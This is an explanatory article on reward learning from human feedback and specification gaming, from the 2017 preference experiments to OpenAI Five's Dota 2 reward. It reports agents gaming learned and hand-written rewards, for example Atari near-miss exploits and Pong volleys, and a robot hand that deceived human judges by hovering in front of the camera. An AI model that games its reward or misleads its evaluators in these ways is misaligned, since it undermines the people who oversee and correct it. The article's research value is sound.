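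The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and included a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a pole to balance. With 700 human labels per task, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the real reward, although their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful as synthetic labels and equally useful.

Every human-feedback result comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. An author gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks because time was short. On the hopper task, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, and the effect is visible in the learning curve.

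With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward, which is odd because those labels contain nothing that isn't in the reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. One of the paper's three NIPS 2017 reviewers found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The conference version adds that the scale of the rewards, or a term that encourages exploration, might also explain the gap. No human judged anything in those runs, so they aren't evidence for using human judgment.

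The built-in robot rewards also penalized the agent for using large forces at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see force. That was fair for their purposes, but it meant they didn't test human judges on a part of the goal where they would have failed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found evidence of this limit when two researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score on simple handling tasks (0.78) but poorly on patient-care tasks (0.36). One robot that scored well at scratching an itch had at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

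Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human labels per game, the results ranged from good to useless. With synthetic labels, the method matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels.

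On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Leike and colleagues write in the DeepMind announcement that the method failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout, but the paper counts Breakout as a substantial improvement, with scores of 20, or 50 given enough synthetic labels. For comparison, A2C averaged 303 on Breakout when Schulman and colleagues trained it on the game's own score.

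The experiments showed that the method was affordable. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and a person saw about half a percent of them (5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps). Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already so close, they saw little to gain from cutting the number of labels much further. The reviewers thought the underlying idea was not new (one called the contribution "rather incremental"), and the paper itself presents its main contribution as one of scale.

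### Why human labels won on Ant and Enduro

On two tasks, human labels did better than the built-in reward would suggest. These look like the best cases for human judgment in the set.

On Ant, human labels worked clearly better than the same number of synthetic ones. The researchers had told contractors to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The contractors were therefore applying a better rule, but the researchers had written it, and a programmer could probably have coded much the same rule.

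On Enduro, an agent trained on human labels outperformed A2C trained on the game's own score. The score rewards overtaking, but an agent that steers at random almost never overtakes, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, which rewarded the agent long before it first overtook one. This is another instance of reward shaping, based here on the labellers' judgment. Leike and colleagues describe the result as superhuman.

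But Enduro's score was a good measure of the goal. Schulman and colleagues trained agents directly on that score and got 0.0 with A2C and 758 with PPO. In *SLM Lab* (2019), a later benchmark of the same algorithms, PPO got 1,926. One variant of A2C again got 0.0, while another, which estimated how good each action was in a different way, got 787. The same hand-written reward worked once the learning algorithm was better. Christiano and colleagues note that their Enduro result is comparable to that of DQN, an older algorithm.

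The boat had the opposite problem because it easily earned points for the wrong behavior. The Ant and Enduro results show that human labels can make a task easier to learn, but in neither case did people catch an agent that was earning its reward in the wrong way.

### An independent reproduction

Single runs are unreliable evidence in this field. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the system from the published description as a side project, which took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about $850 in computing. One bug, a failure to normalize the data going into the reward model, took a couple of months to find, partly because the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout. Near the end, Rahtz reran a setting that had trained successfully on the simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, and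 it worked in one run out of three.

According to Rahtz's code repository, the reproduction successfully used synthetic labels to train an agent to play Pong and human labels to train another to keep level with traffic in Enduro. The Enduro agent took about two and a half hours to train, including an hour spent collecting the first 500 comparisons. Rahtz had limited the length of the game so that the weather on screen would not change.

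Rahtz's reproduction also worked with a simpler setup. It used a single reward model, chose the clips at random, and left out the 10 percent error rate. The core of the method evidently doesn't depend on those refinements, at least on easy tasks. On Enduro, Rahtz wondered whether the network was just memorizing positions, because the human ends up labelling nearly every position the car can take. On Pong, the learned reward seemed to rise slightly each time the agent hit the ball, although the synthetic labels came from a score that changes only when a point is won or lost. This gives some support to the idea that learned rewards are better shaped.

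### Goals that came with no reward

A benchmark with a known reward is a convenient test, but the method is meant for tasks that have none. Christiano and colleagues trained three such behaviours, with the authors themselves giving the feedback:

- The hopper learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. In that time the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.
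- Half-Cheetah, a flat running robot with two legs, learned to move forward on one of them, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
- The car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars, from about 1,300 comparisons. It stayed almost exactly even for much of the time but got confused when the background changed.

With no reward to measure against, the evidence for these is a set of videos and the authors' descriptions.

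Of the 2017 experiments, the Enduro one most resembles the boat case. Enduro awards points for overtaking, but the researchers wanted a different behavior and trained it with human comparisons alone. Someone who wanted the boat to finish its race could presumably have done the same. Because the Enduro agent never received the game's points, the experiment shows that comparisons can replace a score, but not what happens when an agent gets both.

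### The backflip in code

The backflip became the best-known result, partly because OpenAI set it beside a hand-written alternative. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI reports spending two hours on a reward function for the same robot and prints the code. Written as a formula, the reward at each step is:

$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{power} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

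Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current version of the robot, makes it possible to work out what each term measures:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| backroll | How fast the torso is rotating backwards |
| height | How high the torso is, in metres |
| power ("vel_act" in the code) | The force applied at each of the three joints times the speed at which that joint is turning, added up |
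| backslide | How fast the torso is moving backwards |

The formula rewards rotating backwards, and the reward is larger if the robot is high up, driving its joints hard and travelling backwards. A torso 1.25 metres up, rotating backwards at 5 radians per second with no joint power or backward travel, scores 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9, per step. Standing still scores zero, and rolling forwards loses points.

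The reward function is decently designed. Without the bonuses in brackets, the rewards would add up to the total angle the robot has turned backwards, so rocking back and forth would earn nothing, for the same reason that potential-based rewards cancel around a loop. The bonuses don't quite cancel, so a robot that rocked backwards while high and forwards while low would earn a small net reward, but a real flip earns far more.

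The formula has no term for landing upright, pausing between flips or looking graceful. In Gymnasium's version of the robot, it would also require changing the default settings, which end the episode when the torso tips too far and so would stop any flip halfway. OpenAI acknowledges that its hand-written reward does produce a backflip, and objects only that the result is "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human feedback.

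This comparison is weak evidence that human judgment works better than a hand-written reward. It involves one robot, one trick and one formula. The same small team gave the feedback, wrote the rival reward and decided which flip looked better, with no outside raters and no count of failed flips. The person giving feedback could favour elegance in each of 900 choices, while the formula has no term for it, so judging the two flips on elegance gives the human feedback an advantage. The times are not quite comparable either, since "less than an hour" covers making the comparisons but not building the system that uses them. The hand-written reward also succeeded, and nothing in the footnote suggests that the agent found an exploit in it.

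Reward functions written as code have since done better on this task. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions from short descriptions of a task. A hopper trained on one of them did a backflip in 100 of 100 attempts and a front flip in 99. These researchers also judged their own videos, and they checked only whether the robot had flipped, not how the flip looked. GPT-4 may also have been trained on OpenAI's formula, which had been public for years. Still, Christiano and colleagues had thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviour by hand, and by 2023 a program could write one without any human feedback.

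Newer systems of this kind revise their own code in response to the results, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. That ranking depends on benchmark scores, which are also hand-written rewards. On one benchmark's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than three quarters of the available reward, but the human raters found that all 9 moved unnaturally. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well.

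A better test of how hard it is to write rewards by hand comes from Muslimani and colleagues. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft so that it matched an expert's choices between pairs of clips. Five could see only the total reward that their weights gave each clip. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 20 percent of the time on average, and the spread of the results is consistent with one person's agents landing nearly always and the other four's almost never. The other six practitioners also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents landed 63 percent of the time. The groups are tiny, and nobody could train an agent between attempts, as a designer normally would. The group that did better still wrote its rewards by hand,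 but used the human comparisons to check them.

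## Agents that exploited the learned reward, 2017 and 2018

Agents also exploited learned rewards from the start. OpenAI and DeepMind each described an example in their announcements of the 2017 paper. In OpenAI's example, a robot hand fooled the people judging it. In DeepMind's, after people stopped giving feedback, the agent found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

### A hand in front of the camera

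OpenAI wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI describes the case in two sentences and a short animation, and doesn't report how many runs ended this way. The paper doesn't mention the case, although Krakovna and colleagues cite the paper as its source.

The trick worked because a single camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. A point Z metres in front of the camera and X metres to the right of its axis appears in the image at a horizontal position proportional to X/Z. For a ball 2 metres away and 20 centimetres to the right, X/Z is 0.1. It is also 0.1 for fingertips 1.5 metres away and 15 centimetres to the right, so they cover the ball in the image even though they are half a metre closer to the camera. The hand looks a third larger than it would at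 the ball's distance, but that is easy to miss in a clip of one or two seconds.

More comparisons from the same camera would not have helped. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a judge who sees only part of what happened. Call the true course of events s, its real return G(s), and the judge's view of it o(s). The judge assigns a probability B to each course of events s′ that could have produced that view, and compares clips by the return they expect:

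$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

If each course of events always produces the same view, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0, and a viewer who sees the hand overlap the ball thinks a grasp is 80 percent likely. The real and fake grasps then both receive a reward of 0.8, and hovering is presumably much easier to learn than closing fingers around a ball.

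Lang and colleagues prove that if an agent trained to maximize G_obs falls short of the best possible behaviour, it leads the judge to overrate it by more than the best behaviour would ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifices real value to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or does both. The hand is a case of deceptive inflation, a term that describes the effect on the judge and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

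OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth. People could then tell a real grasp from a hovering hand, so their comparisons could train the reward model to do the same. The lines resolved only one ambiguity, which somebody had already noticed. In a simulator, a researcher can check where the hand is, but on a physical task somebody would have to think of adding a second camera or a touch sensor.

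A hand-written reward could have used the distance between the fingers and the object, taken directly from the simulator, which doesn't depend on the camera angle. It might well have failed in some other way. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that earned reward for the height of a Lego brick's bottom face, and flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. But the grasping trick shows that replacing a formula with a human judge can introduce a flaw that the formula didn't have.

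### Endless volleys in Pong

Christiano and colleagues found the Pong volleys while removing parts of their system one at a time. In the variant that produced the volleys, the agent received all its labels at the start of training. The labels were synthetic, so they contained no human errors. The agent still sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

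Early in training, the paddle moves more or less at random and misses most balls, so the clips show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model can learn from them that letting the ball past is bad, but it learns much less about winning.

The policy then gets better at returning the ball, which the reward model has learned to reward. Soon it plays mostly long volleys, which almost never appeared in the labelled clips. The reward model still scores every moment of a volley, but almost no comparisons have tested those scores. If the scores are too high, training makes volleys more frequent, and no new labels are collected to correct them.

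Even a small error in the reward model can be enough to encourage endless volleys. Suppose winning a point is worth 1 and the model wrongly gives 0.01 for each step of a volley. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used on Atari, an endless volley returns 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as winning a point immediately.

Christiano and colleagues stress that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues, in DeepMind's announcement, stress that the model overpredicts the reward in unfamiliar situations. The two explanations are compatible. If the model has learned no reward for winning, it scores a volley as highly as a win, and any overprediction raises the volley's score above the win's.

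The paper concludes that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns. That is a reasonable lesson from this failure, but new labels would correct the reward model only if the agent still won a point now and then, because comparing two clips of volleying yields a tie.

### Nine Atari games with demonstrations

DeepMind and OpenAI published the next large test, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, in November 2018. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept six of the seven games from 2017 and dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which random exploration rarely finds any reward.

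An expert game tester first played three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate this play, then trained on a reward model while comparisons continued to arrive. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps. In some runs, the system also created labels by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. In most experiments, a program labeled the other comparisons. The agent learned with a version of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

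The demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The table gives average scores for the runs with automatic labels, the expert, and the same algorithm trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Human expert | Agent with learned reward | Agent with the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
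| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than the game's score in Pong and Private Eye, and worse in the other seven games. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the labels covered less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

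The worst result was in Seaquest and involved a loophole the researchers had left open. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. As in 2017, the researchers had replaced the end of each game with a penalty, but this one was too small. An agent that never surfaced gained more from the extra time spent shooting than it lost by running out of air.

Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward. When a clip worth 10 points loses, the label is the same whether the other clip was worth 11 points or 100. In Seaquest, the reward model therefore undervalued bringing divers to the surface relative to shooting enemies.

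### Near misses that earned reward

Ibarz and colleagues tested the quality of the learned rewards by freezing the reward model from the best run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a fixed reward model should make the task easier than one that changes during training. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

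In those three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed. Agents trained with continued feedback averaged about 35,000, 3,000 and 52,000 points, respectively. The paper plots the collapse for one run per game and doesn't give the final scores as numbers. Later work on language models calls this divergence overoptimization.

The public list *Specification Gaming Examples* describes what the agents did that the reward model rewarded. In Hero, the agent fired shots that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it seemed about to grab a key but didn't, and in Private Eye, it seemed about to catch a suspect.

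Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing in the learned reward. Because each label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps, the reward model can't easily isolate the step that earned the points, and it may reward the moment just before. This hardly changes the total as long as reaching for the key nearly always ends in getting it. But a new agent can learn to reach for the key and stop short, because it can repeat that for more reward, while it can pick up the key only once.

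In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had suggested that learned rewards might be better shaped than the originals, because they credit behaviour that usually comes before a reward. Here that property was a flaw, because a reward model can give points for approaching the key without taking them back when the agent turns away, as a potential-based reward would.

Ibarz and colleagues reply that continued feedback closes such loopholes, because the judge can mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes common in the agent's play. They saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, and they conclude that their method effectively prevents it in Atari games. Even under continued feedback, they saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

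This is decent evidence, but most of it comes from a program that was always available and always labelled clips correctly. The program labelled new clips every 100,000 steps, while human contractors did so about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. An exploit could therefore spread for about twelve times as many steps before a person could object.

### When the contractors' labels were the problem

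When Ibarz and colleagues ran their system with human labels, continued feedback was not enough. Human labels led to better results than the program's labels only in BeamRider, and to clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball on purpose and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked down clips in which the character died. The game itself doesn't penalize death, and the agent became passive. Contractors also mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

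The paper treats these cases as a mismatch between the contractors' goal and the game's, which it separates from reward hacking. But an agent that gives up a ball to earn an easy hit fits the usual definition of reward hacking. More labels of the same kind would not have stopped it, because the reward was learned from such labels. The claim that reward hacking persisted only when feedback was frozen therefore depends on excluding such cases.

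The labellers' reward shaping had helped the agent in Enduro in 2017, but the 2018 experiments showed that shaping could also hurt it. Contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Their preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

### Rewards that fail to train a second agent

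The 2018 description of the frozen-model test was half a page long. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues made the test the basis of a study, using labels that a program generated from the true reward. On the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling and kept the number of labels fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each model.

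The first agent improved with longer training, but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model gets little training on the bad and middling behaviour that a beginner has to get past. If so, Ibarz and colleagues may have made failure more likely by taking the reward model from the best run. McKinney and colleagues caution that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

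In a small two-room world, they found that a single reward model often gave spuriously high rewards in places the first agent had rarely visited, and some new agents went there and earned almost no real reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failures because the models' errors partly cancelled out. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single reward model because they had found that choosing clips by an ensemble's disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

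McKinney and colleagues argue that a learned reward doesn't really describe the task if it works only for the agent trained alongside it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had presented its method as a way to communicate goals, but on this view it is closer to a way of training one particular agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* reaches a similar view from theory, suggesting that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to optimize.

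Some corrected rewards still work when used to train new agents. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to repair a flawed proxy reward. New agents trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used.

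### DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda

Also in November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a long-term plan for research on learned rewards. They propose using feedback from users to learn what they want, and reinforcement learning to find a way to achieve it. They reprint one of the frozen-model plots and list reward hacking as one of five main challenges.

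Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits errors in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example by altering the feedback or the code. The Atari exploits are reward gaming. A better reward model would in principle fix them, but Leike and colleagues describe uncertainty about whether this can work in practice as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They cite the two Atari papers as part of their evidence that it can.

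Errors in unfamiliar situations may be so large because many neural networks extend their predictions in a straight line beyond their training data. The predicted reward can then grow without limit as the input becomes more extreme.

The first remedy they discuss is continued feedback, but it only reacts to what the agent has already done. That is fine in Pong but not for a cooking robot that might serve something poisonous, since the user needs to rule that out before it happens once. They therefore want feedback on hypothetical situations, perhaps described in words, because generated videos of things the agent has never done could be incomprehensible. They also propose training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, which a user could then review and label. They warn that even if this worked, it might require too many labels to be practical.

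None of this helps with tasks where the judge can't tell good work from bad. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones. A person judging a machine-written novel, for instance, could use one assistant to summarize the plot and another to check the grammar. For the robot hand, an assistant might report whether the fingers were touching the object. But people would train the assistants with the same method, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round to the next.

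## Hand-written rewards in OpenAI's games and robots, 2018 and 2019

While DeepMind was planning how to learn rewards from people, OpenAI kept using hand-written rewards in its game and robot projects. Some of the agents behaved unexpectedly, and OpenAI described each case in a few sentences. But OpenAI also used a hand-written reward to train its best-known game-playing agent, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019.

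### Score loops in Gym Retro

In May 2018, OpenAI expanded Gym Retro, its successor to Universe, to more than 1,000 games for old consoles such as the Sega Genesis. While developing the platform, OpenAI rewarded agents for increasing the score and found that in many games the agents farmed points and ignored the "implicit mission". Two clips in the announcement show characters in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance stuck in endless loops that earned points quickly.

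The flaw was in the reward, as it was with the boat, because the games ran as their makers had built them.

The evidence is weaker than for the boat, which Clark and Amodei claimed scored higher by circling than it could by finishing normally. OpenAI makes no such claim about the two loops and gives no scores, so the agents may never have found the way forward.

In the announcement, OpenAI concludes that simple rewards, such as a game's score, can lead to undesirable behaviour. It adds that it had discussed this before, almost certainly meaning the boat. It also describes a game where the score works well. In Gradius, a shooting game, players get points for each enemy they shoot and have to dodge to stay alive, so an agent that collects points is mostly playing as intended.

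In the announcement, OpenAI calls for new techniques only for games that have rare rewards or require long-term planning. It doesn't propose human feedback, although Tom Brown, a co-author of the 2017 preference paper, had contributed to early versions of Gym Retro. Cost was probably not the obstacle, since comparisons for 1,000 games would have cost about $36,000 at the 2017 estimate of $36 in labour per Atari game. Quality may have been a bigger problem, given the uneven Atari results of 2017.

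### Through the walls of a Sonic level

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) had announced a competition based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games. Contestants could train on one set of levels, and OpenAI then tested their algorithms on new ones, allowing about 18 hours of play on each. One clip shows a policy trained with PPO slipping through the walls of a level, which let it move right and score higher.

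Moving right is roughly what a player in a Sonic level is supposed to do. The flaw was in the simulator, either in the game's own code or in the emulator (the program that imitates the old console). OpenAI presents the clip as another example of how "particular reward functions" can lead to odd behaviour, but this explanation doesn't fit well, because even a reward for reaching the end of the level would favour a shortcut through the wall.

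Human feedback might have discouraged the trick, but only if the people giving it considered it cheating. Some players competing for record times use such glitches on purpose. OpenAI doesn't suggest human feedback here either.

The contest involved transfer learning, one of the remedies that Clark and Amodei had suggested for the boat. PPO performed nearly twice as well on the new levels when it was first trained on the practice levels. But the agents still received a reward on each new level, so the contest tested whether skills carried over, not whether an agent could work out a new game's goal.

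### The table in FetchPush

In February 2018, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, released a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In one of them, FetchPush, an arm with locked fingers has to push a box to a target location on a table. The reward at each step is:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the box is within 5 cm of the target} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

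*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot arm that brought a box to its target by moving the table instead of the box. A user named Chopra posted the case in 2018 on the issue tracker for OpenAI's software, so it wasn't one of OpenAI's own experiments.

The task description refers to a location on the table, but the code compares two positions in space, which is equivalent only while the table stays still. The flaw is in the simulator if the designers meant the table to be fixed, because the arm could shift it, and in the reward if they meant it to be movable, because the reward gives no weight to leaving it in place. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had described the same kind of omission in its example of a robot that knocks over a vase. Either fixing the table in place or measuring the box's position relative to it would solve the problem. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation,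 success in the current version still depends only on the 5 cm distance.

The training method may have made the trick easier to find. Chopra's arm learned through hindsight experience replay. If the box ends up in the wrong place, this method also stores the attempt as if that place had been the target, and so counts it as a success. An arm that bumps the table and shifts the box would then learn that bumping the table moves the box.

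In OpenAI's own tests with hindsight experience replay, Plappert and colleagues got better results from the all-or-nothing reward than from one that rose steadily as the object approached its goal. They suggest that a network can predict success or failure more easily than an exact distance, and that a distance-based reward pushes the agent towards one strategy, such as turning an object directly towards its goal when it might be better to get a good grip first. The all-or-nothing reward leaves the method open, so the agent can get a better grip first, but it can also move the table.

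OpenAI later trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robot hand, and reports that it also ran on a physical hand. A policy that relied on a flaw in the simulator would probably have failed on the physical hand.

### The key that came back

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for reinforcement learning because an agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) addresses this by starting the agent near the end of a recorded game. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen made the recording with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent trained with PPO on the game's score. Each time it matched or beat the recorded score for the remaining stretch in at least 20 percent of attempts, the starting point moved back a little, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

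The agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording. It picked up more diamonds, and a little over four minutes into the video it used a key that had reappeared, which never happened in the recording. The researchers called this exploiting "a flaw in the emulator" in the notes to their code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018). *Specification Gaming Examples* repeats that description but adds that the key's return may be an intended feature.

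The researchers later came to the same view. In December, Salimans and Chen (2018) wrote in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that the key reappears once enough time has passed, and called this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". On this account, the agent had found a rule of the game that its trainers didn't know, and the case isn't an exploit because neither the simulator nor the reward had a flaw.

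It can be hard to tell an exploit from a discovery. Krakovna and colleagues' article on specification gaming (DeepMind, 2020) places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the robot that flipped a Lego brick instead of stacking it to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and helped it win. The article offers no objective way to separate the two, and in practice the distinction depends on what the designers wanted.

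Salimans and Chen write that, unlike imitation, their method optimizes "what we care about — the game score". The score was the standard measure of success in research on Montezuma's Revenge, so optimizing it did not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's warning about scores two months before the July post. On CoastRunners, an agent trained this way could still have learned to circle.

Agents can exploit the score in Montezuma's Revenge too. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a 2019 agent from another group that used a bug to stay in the treasure room at the end of a level and collect unlimited points.

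### The reward for Dota 2

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five players fight over a map. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for the agent.

OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one neural network and trained with PPO, mostly by playing against itself. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding 3,140 abandoned games, which were counted as wins, the rate is still about 99 percent. OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and followed hand-written rules for which items to buy.

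The reward came from people who knew the game. According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team wrote it once at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. The goal was to win, but a reward for winning comes only at the end and gives little indication of which of the thousands of earlier actions helped. The team therefore also rewarded events that players generally consider good. The main terms were:

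| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | All five heroes |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Recovering or losing health | Up to 2 in either direction | The hero concerned |
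| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |

Killing an enemy has a negative weight because it also earns a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. Destroying one barracks has a larger weight than winning, but every reward except the one for winning or losing shrinks during the game, and after T minutes it is multiplied by 0.6 to the power of T/10. Destroying a barracks after 40 minutes therefore earns 0.78 points, while winning still earns 5. Berner and colleagues introduced this rule because heroes become so powerful that the late game would otherwise supply most of the reward, and the agent would neglect the opening.

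OpenAI's researchers describe the formula as loosely modeled on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantees don't apply to it. The health term comes close to meeting the conditions for those guarantees. It depends on the hero's current health, so apart from discounting and the reward's shrinking over time, a hero who loses health and recovers it gains no net reward. The gold term doesn't meet the conditions, because a hero keeps the reward after spending or losing the gold. In principle, the agent could therefore have learned to collect gold rather than win, much as the boat hit targets rather than finish the race.

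### Making the reward zero-sum

One safeguard was to subtract the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward:

$$r_i' = r_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in \text{enemies}} r_j$$

After the subtraction, the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. When it introduced the agent in June 2018, OpenAI (2018) said it did this "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations".

Such situations are a particular danger when an agent plays against itself. In 80 percent of training games, the current policy controlled both teams, so training would reinforce any habit that brought reward to both. Suppose all ten heroes avoid each other and each collects 500 gold a minute. Before the shrinking over time, each would earn 3 points a minute without the subtraction and nothing with it. If one team's heroes each collect 600 a minute and the other's 500, the subtraction leaves each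 hero on the first team earning 0.6 points a minute and each on the second losing 0.6.

Even with the subtraction, a team that is far ahead can earn more reward by stalling. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of its heroes gains 400 more gold a minute than the average opponent, and that the team could win at any time. With the discount factor of 0.9997 that OpenAI reported in June 2018, postponing the win by a minute loses about 0.63 points. After 10 minutes of play, the extra gold is worth 1.44 points a minute, so stalling earns more reward if only these two terms are counted. After 40 minutes, the extra gold is worth 0.31 points a minute, so the team should finish the game. The paper reports no stalling, and the two games against OG lasted 38 and 21 minutes.

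Another adjustment, called team spirit, controlled how much the heroes shared. With team spirit τ, each hero received:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρᵢ is what the hero earned on its own and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, a τ of 0 leaves all 5 points with that hero, and a τ of 1 gives each hero 1 point. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training, so the heroes first learned which of their own actions earned reward and later played to raise the team's average.

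### What happened without the extra rewards

Berner and colleagues tested parts of the reward by removing or changing them in smaller training runs. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses, in which a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 percent of games.

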